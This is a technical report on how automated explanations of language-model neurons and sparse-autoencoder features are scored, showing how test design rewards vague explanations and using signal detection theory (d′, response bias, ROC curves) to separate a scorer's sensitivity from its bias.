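# Separating sensitivity from response bias when scoring explanations of model internals

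## What does it mean to score an explanation of a feature?

Automated interpretability methods use one language model to write short descriptions of the internal workings of another. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes many thousands of internal numbers at each token. Researchers want to know what each of these numbers responds to. A number might respond to legal clauses, to references to the 1980s, or to no pattern that a person could describe in a sentence.

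The neuron is the oldest unit of study. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of a feed-forward layer, the part of the network that transforms each token's representation separately. A neuron fires on a token when its activation, meaning its value on that token, is above zero. Neurons are hard to describe because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. The usual account is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them.

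A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo this mixing. Researchers train it to rebuild the activations at one point in the language model from a much larger set of units, while keeping nearly all of those units at zero on any given token. Each unit is a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. One feature in the largest SAE fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and more weakly on other monuments and tourist sights. In this report, "feature" means any single internal quantity that someone wants to explain, including a neuron.

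Nobody can inspect 34 million features by hand. Manual inspection was already impractical for neurons in networks with tens of billions of parameters, according to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). In the paper of the same name, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly. Since no person will check most of these explanations, the score is often the only way to tell a usable one from a useless one.

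### From activations to a sentence

Many researchers now use the pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features, runs a version of the pipeline's code (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*).

Paulo and colleagues ran the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of a public training corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired. They then gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short texts on which one feature was active. Each text was 32 tokens long, with markers around the active tokens and the strength of each activation listed after the text. For one feature, the texts included the fragments "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's explanation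 was a sentence that began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and went on to mention a return, a reversal or a shift in position. Finally, a scorer, also a language model, received the explanation and a new set of texts and had to predict which of them activated the feature, without access to the activations.

The explanation depends on which examples the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations of one feature, it described the concept of a buffer, something that shields one thing from another. When they drew examples from the whole range of activations, the explanation also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. On a test of whole texts, the broader explanation had an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

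The test must use texts the explainer hasn't seen, because otherwise an explanation that merely listed the explainer's examples would score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for explaining and testing, about 500,000 tokens of each, and has two models from different developers test each other's explanations.

A text is activating if the feature's activation on it exceeds a chosen threshold; all other texts are non-activating, or negatives. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) sets the threshold at zero and treats a whole text as activating if the feature is active on at least one token. A higher threshold would reclassify weakly activating texts, which are often the hardest to explain, as negatives.

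### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the original test of an explanation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bills and colleagues ran it. They recorded each neuron's activations on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens and asked GPT-4 to explain the neuron from the five excerpts with the highest peak activations. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of unseen excerpts. In a common version of the procedure, the simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities.

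The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones, over all tokens of all the excerpts together:

r = covariance(real, predicted) / (standard deviation of real × standard deviation of predicted)

The correlation r equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the simulator needs to predict the pattern of activations but not their scale. Since a neuron rarely fires, a few random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, on a mix of the most strongly activating excerpts and random ones.

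Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction at every token. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its own pipeline and roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. The pipeline's two main tests require only one yes-or-no answer per text.

In detection, the scorer judges which whole texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues' prompt tells the scorer that it is a meticulous linguistics researcher, gives it the explanation and five texts in shuffled order, and tells it to return only a list of five ones and zeros. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the explanation is about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position", and the texts concern a tight end, the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end, videos that are not eligible for advertising, and a tackle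 and a guard. The model answer is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Oddly, the third text gets a zero and the fifth a one, although neither mentions a tight end. A scorer could reject both by reading the explanation strictly or accept both by reading it loosely, so it has to decide for itself how close a match must be before it answers yes.

Fuzzing works at the level of tokens. The scorer sees texts with markers around some tokens and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI's version uses only texts that activate the feature. It takes seven texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and marks the active tokens in five of them and other tokens in the remaining two. A "positive" in fuzzing is therefore a correctly marked text, and a negative may be a text that activates the feature but has the wrong tokens marked.

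The same explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature explained as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs also appear in many texts where the feature is inactive. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator had to identify which part of the address activated the feature. The scores partly agree with human ratings. On 81 explanations that people had also rated, the rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

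### Counting right and wrong answers

Each yes or no answer in a detection test falls into one of four cells. Suppose a scorer judges 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts, the mixture in EleutherAI's detection test. The answers below are invented for illustration.

| | Scorer answers yes | Scorer answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Feature not active | 2 (false alarms) | 18 (correct rejections) | 20 |

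The basic rates all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | hits / activating texts | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | false alarms / non-activating texts | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| Accuracy | correct answers / all answers | 58/70 = 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | (H + 1 − F) / 2 | (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 |
| Precision on the test | hits / yes answers | 40/42 = 0.95 |

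In machine learning, the hit rate is usually called recall. Balanced accuracy gives the two rows of the first table equal weight, however many texts each contains. A scorer that answered yes to all 70 texts would have an accuracy of 50/70, or 0.71, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, the same as guessing at random. When there are equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal, as they are when Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on 100 of each.

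Precision needs more care. In this example 71 per cent of the test texts activate the feature, and no real feature of interest is anything like so common. The firing rate is the share of ordinary texts (or of tokens, where stated) on which a feature is active, and Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of their data. Take a firing rate of one text in 1,000 and keep the same H and F. Out of 100,000 ordinary texts, 100 activate the feature and the scorer catches 80 of them. Of the other 99,900 it wrongly accepts 9,990. Precision is then 80/10,070, or about 0.8 per cent, where the test suggested 95. In general, with firing rate π,

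precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

and a precision without a stated firing rate means very little.

Researchers do not agree on which of these numbers to call the detection score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses plain accuracy, and EleutherAI uses balanced accuracy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) use the area under the ROC curve, which covers every possible threshold for answering yes. They also varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the explanation, using SAEs for two language models. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, which is a problem for anyone who uses such scores to compare SAEs.

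### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In the psychology of perception, it is how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, regardless of any inclination to answer yes; a standard measure of it is d-prime. In medicine, it is the hit rate, the share of ill patients whom a test flags. Interpretability researchers often use the medical meaning. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a study of close relatives of SAEs, computes sensitivity as the hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, and Paulo and colleagues use the word in the same way. A scorer that answers yes to everything has perfect sensitivity in the medical sense but none in the psychological sense, because it cannot tell the texts apart.

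The third meaning concerns the feature itself. Templeton and colleagues use "feature sensitivity" for how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its interpretation, and report that they had trouble measuring it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, ask it for ten new texts like them, and count the share of the new texts on which the feature fires. They leave out the explanation so that a poor one cannot lower the result. Their measure differs from an explanation's score. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a conventional test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. *SAGE* (2025) describes a similar test in which a model writes the new sentences from the explanation, and calls the measure "generative accuracy".

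From here on, we use "sensitivity" only in the psychologists' sense, to mean how well the scorer can use the explanation to tell activating texts from non-activating ones, regardless of its threshold for answering yes. We call what medicine calls sensitivity the "hit rate", and we call the scorer's readiness to answer yes its "response bias".

A score should measure how much an explanation helps a scorer tell the texts that activate a feature from the texts that do not. But it also depends on the scorer's threshold and on which texts are in the test and in what proportions.

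## How do common scores come to reward vague explanations?

An explanation that is too broad covers the texts that activate the feature and many others, so the scorer gets more hits but also more false alarms. One that is too narrow produces few false alarms but misses some of the texts that activate the feature. A test can show that an explanation is too broad only if it includes texts that would cause false alarms, and many tests include few or none.

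Some common tests include no negatives, meaning inputs that don't activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes perhaps the most common method, in which researchers show human raters inputs that strongly activate the neuron and ask whether the explanation fits them. The score is the share of inputs that fit, which is a hit rate, so the explanation "any text" would score perfectly. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Top Activations*, attribute unreliable results to testing only the highest-activating inputs, and use a model to choose more informative inputs for the raters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also presents formal checks of whether a measure can detect a bad explanation.

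Tests that use a language model as the scorer usually include negatives, but they can still favour broad explanations. The best-known example comes from simulation.

### The "stop" neuron

The "don't stop" neuron fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that an explanation covering every "stop" still gets a high simulation score. They conclude that the score depends disproportionately on recall, which is the hit rate. Leo Gao discovered the neuron and was the first to notice that explanations were too broad, according to the credits of OpenAI's 2023 neuron project.

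Common scores reward vague explanations because of how the test excerpts are chosen. A top-and-random test mixes a neuron's most strongly activating excerpts with random ones. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), which builds on OpenAI's code, uses five of each, all 64 tokens long. Simulating hundreds of excerpts for every neuron would take too much compute, and Paulo and colleagues say that oversampling top excerpts reduces variance with little compute but also introduces bias.

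An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the neuron fires once in each of the five top excerpts, on the word "stop", which follows "don't" in three of them and "can't" in two. "Stop" appears nowhere else in the test, and every real and predicted activation is either 0 or 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Given the explanation "the word stop", the simulator predicts all 640 tokens correctly, so the correlation is 1. Given "the word stop after don't", it misses two of the five firings, and the correlation falls to 0.77.

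Now take a large sample of ordinary text in which only one "stop" in 20 follows "don't" or "can't". When firing is rare and all values are 0 or 1, the correlation is approximately

r ≈ √(H × precision)

The broad explanation still has a hit rate of 1, but its precision is now 0.05. The narrow explanation never causes a false alarm, so its score does not change.

| Explanation | Hit rate | Precision in ordinary text | r, top-and-random | r, ordinary text |
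|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| "the word stop after don't" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The two tests rank the explanations in opposite orders. The random excerpts are supposed to prevent this, but there are too few. If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the 320 random tokens contain it in only about 3 per cent of tests. Even when it appears, the broad explanation's score falls only to 0.91, still well above the narrow one's.

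Bills and colleagues warned, as reported in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, that top-and-random scoring penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, and so tends to accept overly broad explanations. They also computed a random-only score, which reflects how the neuron behaves in ordinary text but is unreliable when the sample is small.

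A crude prediction can score well on a top-and-random test. OpenAI's published files list the five top excerpts first. After looking at the data, Chen devised a rule that predicts activity throughout those five excerpts and nowhere else. On 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. An explanation that names only the general subject of the top excerpts would push a simulator towards similar predictions.

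OpenAI described a score of at least 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, an explanation accounts for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". This leaves open how the neuron behaves on other inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports "inauspicious" findings from an audit of GPT-4's explanations, even among the top 0.6 per cent of neurons. Atkinson and Feucht, discussing that audit, point out that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague.

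Adding more random text is expensive. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, a tester would need about 156 random excerpts to meet the word once, and would have to run the simulator on all of them. Gao and colleagues considered precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they turned to an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that writes explanations as patterns of words. It takes a text that activates the feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and replaces any token that makes no difference with a wildcard. A computer can search large amounts of text for such patterns with little compute, so both precision and the hit rate are easy to measure. For one feature, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a hit rate of 0.56, which makes it too narrow. However, word patterns can express far less than an English sentence can.

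Gao and colleagues expect the failure to get worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs have sparser and more specific features. A more specific feature can be described too broadly in more ways, and a random text is less likely to reveal the mistake.

### Right about the tokens, wrong about the texts

Fuzzing can overlook a different kind of vagueness. The linking-verb feature from Paulo and colleagues scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Its explanation correctly identified the type of word but included almost nothing about context, except that the tone was often "formal or descriptive". The feature fired, for instance, on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". The scorer correctly accepted this text when the word was marked, but rejected it in detection, where the marks were absent. In detection, it also accepted texts on which the feature was inactive, such as one saying that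 paying to prevent larger problems "is better in the long run".

One explanation scored 0.43 on detection, no better than a random explanation. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random explanations, the median score was 0.51, and half of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.58. The explanation was useless for choosing texts, yet it scored 0.9 on fuzzing.

Fuzzing rewards vague explanations because it makes negatives by marking randomly chosen tokens, and its prompt tells the scorer to accept a text only if every marked token fits the explanation. Suppose one token in 20 is a linking verb and a negative has three marks. All three marks will fall on linking verbs in about one negative in 8,000, so the scorer can reject almost every negative by looking at the type of word, without checking whether the context is right. In EleutherAI's version, the negatives are also activating texts, so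 describing the kind of text in an explanation can't help separate them from the positives.

Two other cases from Paulo and colleagues use a test called embedding scoring. A small model turns the explanation and each text into a list of numbers, and the test ranks the texts by how similar their numbers are to the explanation's. One explanation described words that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement or progression. Its embedding score was 0.74, because most of the activating texts mentioned motion, but its simulation score was 0.04. In one text, the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and missed the real activation in "to close down".

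The reverse happened with a feature for conjunctions and logical operators, which scored 0.73 in simulation and 0.43 on embedding. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit and its installation, but the sentence as a whole has little in common with a description of logical operators.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of score where possible. These cases support that advice, since a test of whole texts can miss vagueness about tokens and a test of marked tokens can miss vagueness about context. But using both would not catch the "stop" explanation, because the random marks in fuzzing would seldom fall on "stop" and the random texts in detection would seldom contain it. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that random negatives cannot show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in a particular context,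 because the word is unlikely to appear in them. A tester has to search for negatives that contain it.

### When a narrow explanation does better

Not every test favours broad explanations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including an automated interpretability score similar to detection. For each of 1,000 features per SAE, GPT-4o mini reads an explanation and judges 14 texts. Ten are random, two have the highest activations, and two are sampled with a preference for stronger activations. The score is plain accuracy.

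What counts as a correct answer for a random text? Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, who used the benchmark to score 90 SAEs of their own, write the score as

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[prediction = label]

where M is the number of texts and the label records whether the feature activates in the text. (They call the result "average precision", a name that usually belongs to a different measure.) A random text on which the feature happens to fire therefore counts as activating. The calculations below assume that this does not happen, which is reasonable for rare features but not for those that fire often.

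With four activating texts and ten negatives, a scorer that always answers no is right on 10 of the 14 and scores 0.714, while one that always answers yes scores 0.286. An explanation that matched nothing would therefore score 0.714, only four correct answers short of a perfect score.

Two explanations of the same feature can get the same score even when one finds far more of the activating texts. In an invented example, the scorer judges four activating texts and ten negatives. With a narrow explanation, it accepts one activating text and no negatives, so H = 0.25 and F = 0. With a broad explanation, it accepts three activating texts and two negatives, so H = 0.75 and F = 0.2. Both explanations score 0.786, because 11 of the 14 answers are correct in each case.

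The proportions of the test produce this tie. If a share w of the texts activates the feature,

accuracy = wH + (1 − w)(1 − F)

Making an explanation broader raises both H and F. Accuracy improves only if H rises by more than (1 − w)/w times as much as F. On SAEBench, (1 − w)/w is 10/4, or 2.5. Going from the narrow explanation to the broad one raises H by 0.5 and F by 0.2, which is exactly 2.5 times as much, so accuracy stays the same. The next table shows the same two explanations on other mixtures.

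| Texts in the test | Gain in H needed per unit of F | Always no | Always yes | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 activating, 10 not (SAEBench) | 2.5 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 100 activating, 100 not (Paulo and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.775 |
| 50 activating, 20 not (EleutherAI) | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.464 | 0.764 |

EleutherAI's mixture reverses the proportions of SAEBench's, so under plain accuracy the narrow explanation would score far below a scorer that answers yes to every example. EleutherAI avoids this by reporting balanced accuracy, which gives the values in the middle row for any mixture.

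So the mixture of texts determines whether a broad or a narrow explanation scores higher, provided that the broad one causes false alarms. The explanation "the word stop" causes few on SAEBench. The texts there are 128 tokens long, so if "stop" occurs once per 10,000 tokens, only 1.3 per cent of random texts contain it. Although SAEBench's proportions favour narrow explanations, "the word stop" would still score higher, averaging 0.99 (H = 1, F = 0.013) against 0.89 for "the word stop after don't" (H = 0.6, F = 0).

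Vagueness lowers an explanation's score more when the explanation covers something common. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to food. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range of activations, it missed the pattern and described tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity. Almost any text contains such tokens, and the explanation scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. When the explainer was given only the strongest activations, it wrote about food, leftovers and eating, and scored 0.89 on both. Random negatives expose an explanation that fits nearly everything, but not one that fits a single rare word in too many contexts.

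### How often scorers say yes

Paulo and colleagues came closest to directly measuring yes rates for broad and narrow explanations, in a comparison on more than 500 features. They generated some explanations from each feature's strongest activations and others from the whole range of activations. They then tested both kinds on activating texts from every tenth of that range and on an equal number of non-activating texts. Explanations based on the strongest activations were more concise and specific. With them, the scorer raised fewer false alarms but had a lower hit rate, which dropped faster as activations became weaker.

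On average, these narrower explanations had lower accuracy on both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues note that testing only the most strongly activating texts would have hidden this loss. Such tests are still used. In the version of detection that van der Ben and colleagues study, the scorer has to separate top-activating texts from random ones. This can hide both kinds of error. An explanation that leaves out the weaker activations loses no accuracy, because the test contains none of them, and an explanation that covers too many uses of a rare word loses almost none.

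The comparison is indirect evidence about breadth, because the breadth of each explanation was a by-product of the examples the explainer saw. A direct test would give the scorer several explanations of the same feature, written to be progressively broader, and count the yes answers to each on the same texts. It would also have to hold constant the scorer's readiness to say yes, because an increase in that readiness raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, just as a broader explanation does.

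## How does signal detection theory separate sensitivity from response bias?

When a scorer says yes more often, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not show whether the explanation is broader or the scorer is less strict. Psychologists had the same problem in hearing tests, where a listener who reports many faint tones may have good hearing or may just be quick to say yes. Signal detection theory describes a listener with two numbers, one for sensitivity and one for response bias. The theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and Green and Swets described its use in psychology in an influential 1966 book.

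The theory also applies outside perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that differences in the radiologists' response biases explained part of the disagreement. Studies of juries found that instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" affect how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. The wording of a prompt might similarly change a scorer's response bias without changing its sensitivity.

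### Evidence and threshold

The theory assumes that each item gives the observer an amount of evidence that a single number can represent. The observer says yes if the evidence exceeds a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. In a detection test, the evidence is how well the scorer thinks a text fits the explanation.

| Signal detection theory | Detection test |
|---|---|
| Signal trial | Activating text |
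| Noise trial | Non-activating text |
| Evidence | How well the text seems to fit the explanation |
| Criterion | How good the fit must be before the scorer says yes |
| Sensitivity | How far apart the evidence for the two kinds of text lies |
| Response bias | Whether the scorer demands a good fit or accepts a poor one |

Activating texts should fit the explanation better on average, but some will fit it badly, perhaps because the explanation leaves out part of what the feature responds to. Some non-activating texts will fit it well by coincidence. The two kinds of text therefore have overlapping distributions of evidence, so no threshold can avoid every mistake. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also some correct rejections into false alarms.

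In the simplest version of the theory, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. The units of evidence are arbitrary, so we can set the mean for non-activating texts to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The mean for activating texts is then d-prime, written d′, which is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. If the scorer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold k, the two rates are

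F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d′ − k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The inverse function, z, turns a share back into a position on the scale. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.841) = 1 and z(0.023) = −2. Applying z to both rates gives

z(F) = −k

z(H) = d′ − k

and subtracting the first line from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The threshold itself is easiest to read as a distance from the neutral point, halfway between the two means, where the evidence is equally likely to come from either kind of text. That distance is

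c = k − d′/2 = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The scorer leans towards no when c is positive and towards yes when c is negative. In the invented detection test from the first section, H was 0.80 and F was 0.10. The formulas give d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = 0.22, so the scorer separates the two kinds of text fairly well and leans slightly towards no.

Different authors measure c from different points. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures it from the mean of the noise distribution. In one example, an observer has 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 noise trials, which gives d′ = 1.17 and c = 0.385. Measured from the neutral point, the same threshold is at −0.20, so the observer leans towards yes even though Landy's c is positive.

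The value of c does not show why the scorer favors one answer over the other. Suppose that a vaguer explanation makes every text, activating or not, seem to fit better by half a standard deviation. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate will then be the same as if the scorer had kept the old explanation and lowered its threshold by that amount. The response bias measured by c can therefore come partly from the explanation. A difference in c is evidence about the scorer's strictness only when the explanation and the texts stay the same.

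Vagueness that adds the same evidence to every text leaves d′ unchanged, but a broader explanation usually improves the fit of some texts more than others. d′ falls if the added evidence goes mostly to non-activating texts, because the distributions move closer together, and rises if it goes mostly to activating texts that the old explanation missed.

### The same explanation at five thresholds

Take an explanation with a d′ of 2, and let only the scorer's threshold change. These values follow from the formulas above.

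| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (very lenient) | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.739 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.812 | 2 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.067 | 0.812 | 2 |
| 1.0 (very strict) | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.739 | 2 |

Balanced accuracy falls from 0.841 to 0.739 when the scorer becomes very strict, although the evidence for every text is the same. Giving equal weight to activating and non-activating texts corrects for their proportions in the test but not for the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov make the same criticism of the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the difference between them and the proportion of correct answers.

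This can lead an evaluator who looks only at balanced accuracy to prefer an explanation that separates the texts less well. With a neutral scorer, an explanation with a d′ of only 1.5 has a balanced accuracy of 0.773, which beats the better explanation's 0.739 with a very strict scorer. Any explanation with a d′ above 1.28 would also beat 0.739 if its scorer were neutral.

Using the same language model to score every explanation doesn't guarantee the same threshold. An explanation full of qualifications ("only in formal legal writing, usually near the end of a clause") might make the scorer more cautious than a loose one would.

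A scorer may also have good reason to lean one way. Landy derives the threshold for an ideal observer, who takes into account how common signals are and what each kind of mistake costs. If all mistakes cost the same and a share w of the test texts is activating, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln((1 − w)/w) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, the best threshold is neutral. With SAEBench's 4 activating texts and 10 negatives, an ideal scorer with a d′ of 2 would set c at 0.46, for a hit rate of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07. With EleutherAI's 50 activating texts and 20 negatives, it would set c at −0.46, for rates of 0.93 and 0.29. A language model may not behave like the ideal observer, and it may not know the proportions. But if its prompt describes them, or if it guesses them from the texts,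 the same explanation could have quite different hit rates on the two tests.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a scorer's performance at every threshold by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. It runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is strictest and the scorer accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where the threshold is most lenient and it accepts everything. If the explanation is useless, the two rates are equal at every threshold and the curve is a diagonal line. A better explanation moves the curve towards the top left corner, where the scorer accepts every activating text and no others. The five rows of the table above are points on a single curve. Changing the threshold moves the scorer along that curve, while changing its sensitivity moves it to a different one.

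The area under the curve (AUC) sums up sensitivity in one number, usually between 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text has more evidence than a randomly chosen non-activating text.

Suppose a scorer rates the fit of seven texts from 0 to 10. The three activating texts get 9, 6 and 4, and the four non-activating texts get 7, 3, 2 and 1. As the threshold drops from 10 to 0, the ROC curve moves up by one third each time the threshold passes an activating text and right by one quarter each time it passes a non-activating text.

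1. The threshold passes 9, an activating text. The hit rate rises to 1/3.
2. It passes 7, a non-activating text. The curve moves right by 1/4 at a height of 1/3, which adds 1/12 to the area.
3. It passes 6 and 4, both activating. The hit rate rises to 1.
4. It passes 3, 2 and 1, all non-activating. The curve moves right by 3/4 at a height of 1, which adds 9/12.

The total area is 10/12, or 0.83. Each time the curve moves right, its height is the share of activating texts that the scorer rated above the non-activating text at that step. Adding up these strips therefore gives the share of pairs in which the activating text has the higher rating. This is true of 10 of the 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs. The two exceptions pair the activating texts rated 6 and 4 with the non-activating text rated 7. (A tie would count as half a pair.) The calculation doesn't use a threshold, and any change to the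 ratings that preserves their order leaves the AUC unchanged.

With normal distributions of equal width, the AUC follows directly from d′. The difference in evidence between a random activating text and a random non-activating one has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For a d′ of 2, this gives 0.921 in all five rows of the table.

The AUC also equals the expected accuracy in two-alternative forced choice, where the observer sees one signal and one noise item together and has to say which is the signal. A scorer would see one activating and one non-activating text and choose the one that fits the explanation better. It is right whenever the activating text has more evidence, and the AUC is the probability of that. The scorer needs no threshold because exactly one of the texts is always activating.

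Forced choice can still suffer from another bias, because people often favour one of the two positions, for example the second of two intervals (Landy). Suppose a scorer with a d′ of 2 treats the first text as if it had one extra standard deviation of evidence. It will be right 98 per cent of the time when the activating text comes first but only 76 per cent when it comes second, so its average accuracy will be 0.872 instead of 0.921. Shuffling the order does not recover this loss, so forced-choice accuracy equals the AUC only for a scorer with no preference between positions.

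### When one distribution is wider than the other

The formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies equally among activating and non-activating texts. This may often be wrong in a detection test. Activating texts can range from strong activations that fit the explanation perfectly to weak ones that hardly fit it, while most random texts have nothing to do with the explanation. The evidence would then vary more among activating texts.

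Let the activating texts have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and keep the non-activating texts at 0 and 1. Then z(F) is still −k, but z(H) becomes (μ − k)/σ. Putting the two together gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

If we convert both axes of the ROC plot to z-scores, the curve becomes a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the non-activating texts divided by that of the activating texts, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions are equally wide.

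When the slope is not 1, d′ changes with the threshold. The next table gives another invented case, with μ = 2 and σ = 1.25, so s = 0.8.

| Threshold (k) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.945 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.159 | 1.8 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 2.0 | 1.77 |

The scorer seems to become more sensitive as it becomes stricter, although only its threshold has changed. The last column shows a measure that takes the slope into account:

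d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

The index d_a is the distance between the means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When the standard deviations are equal (s = 1), d_a equals d′. The AUC is Φ(d_a/√2), which is 0.894 in this example.

An evaluator needs to know s to use d_a, and a single pair of rates cannot provide it. Drawing a line takes at least two points on the curve, and checking that the line is straight takes at least three, because any two points fit a line perfectly. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that an evaluator cannot check the assumptions behind d′ with a yes-or-no test.

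### The trouble with a single pair of rates

A yes-or-no test produces one hit rate (H) and one false-alarm rate (F), which together give one point on an ROC curve. Many curves pass through that point, so any measure of sensitivity has to assume which one is right. Swets argued in 1986 that there is "no model-free approach" to such data. Even balanced accuracy, which looks like a plain count of correct answers, treats all points on a line of the form H = F + constant as equally good, which would be right if the evidence had rectangular distributions. d′ instead assumes a particular family of symmetrical curves.

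Balanced accuracy and d′ agree on which of two explanations is better when one has both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate. They can disagree when one has higher rates of both hits and false alarms, as a broad explanation does compared with a narrow one.

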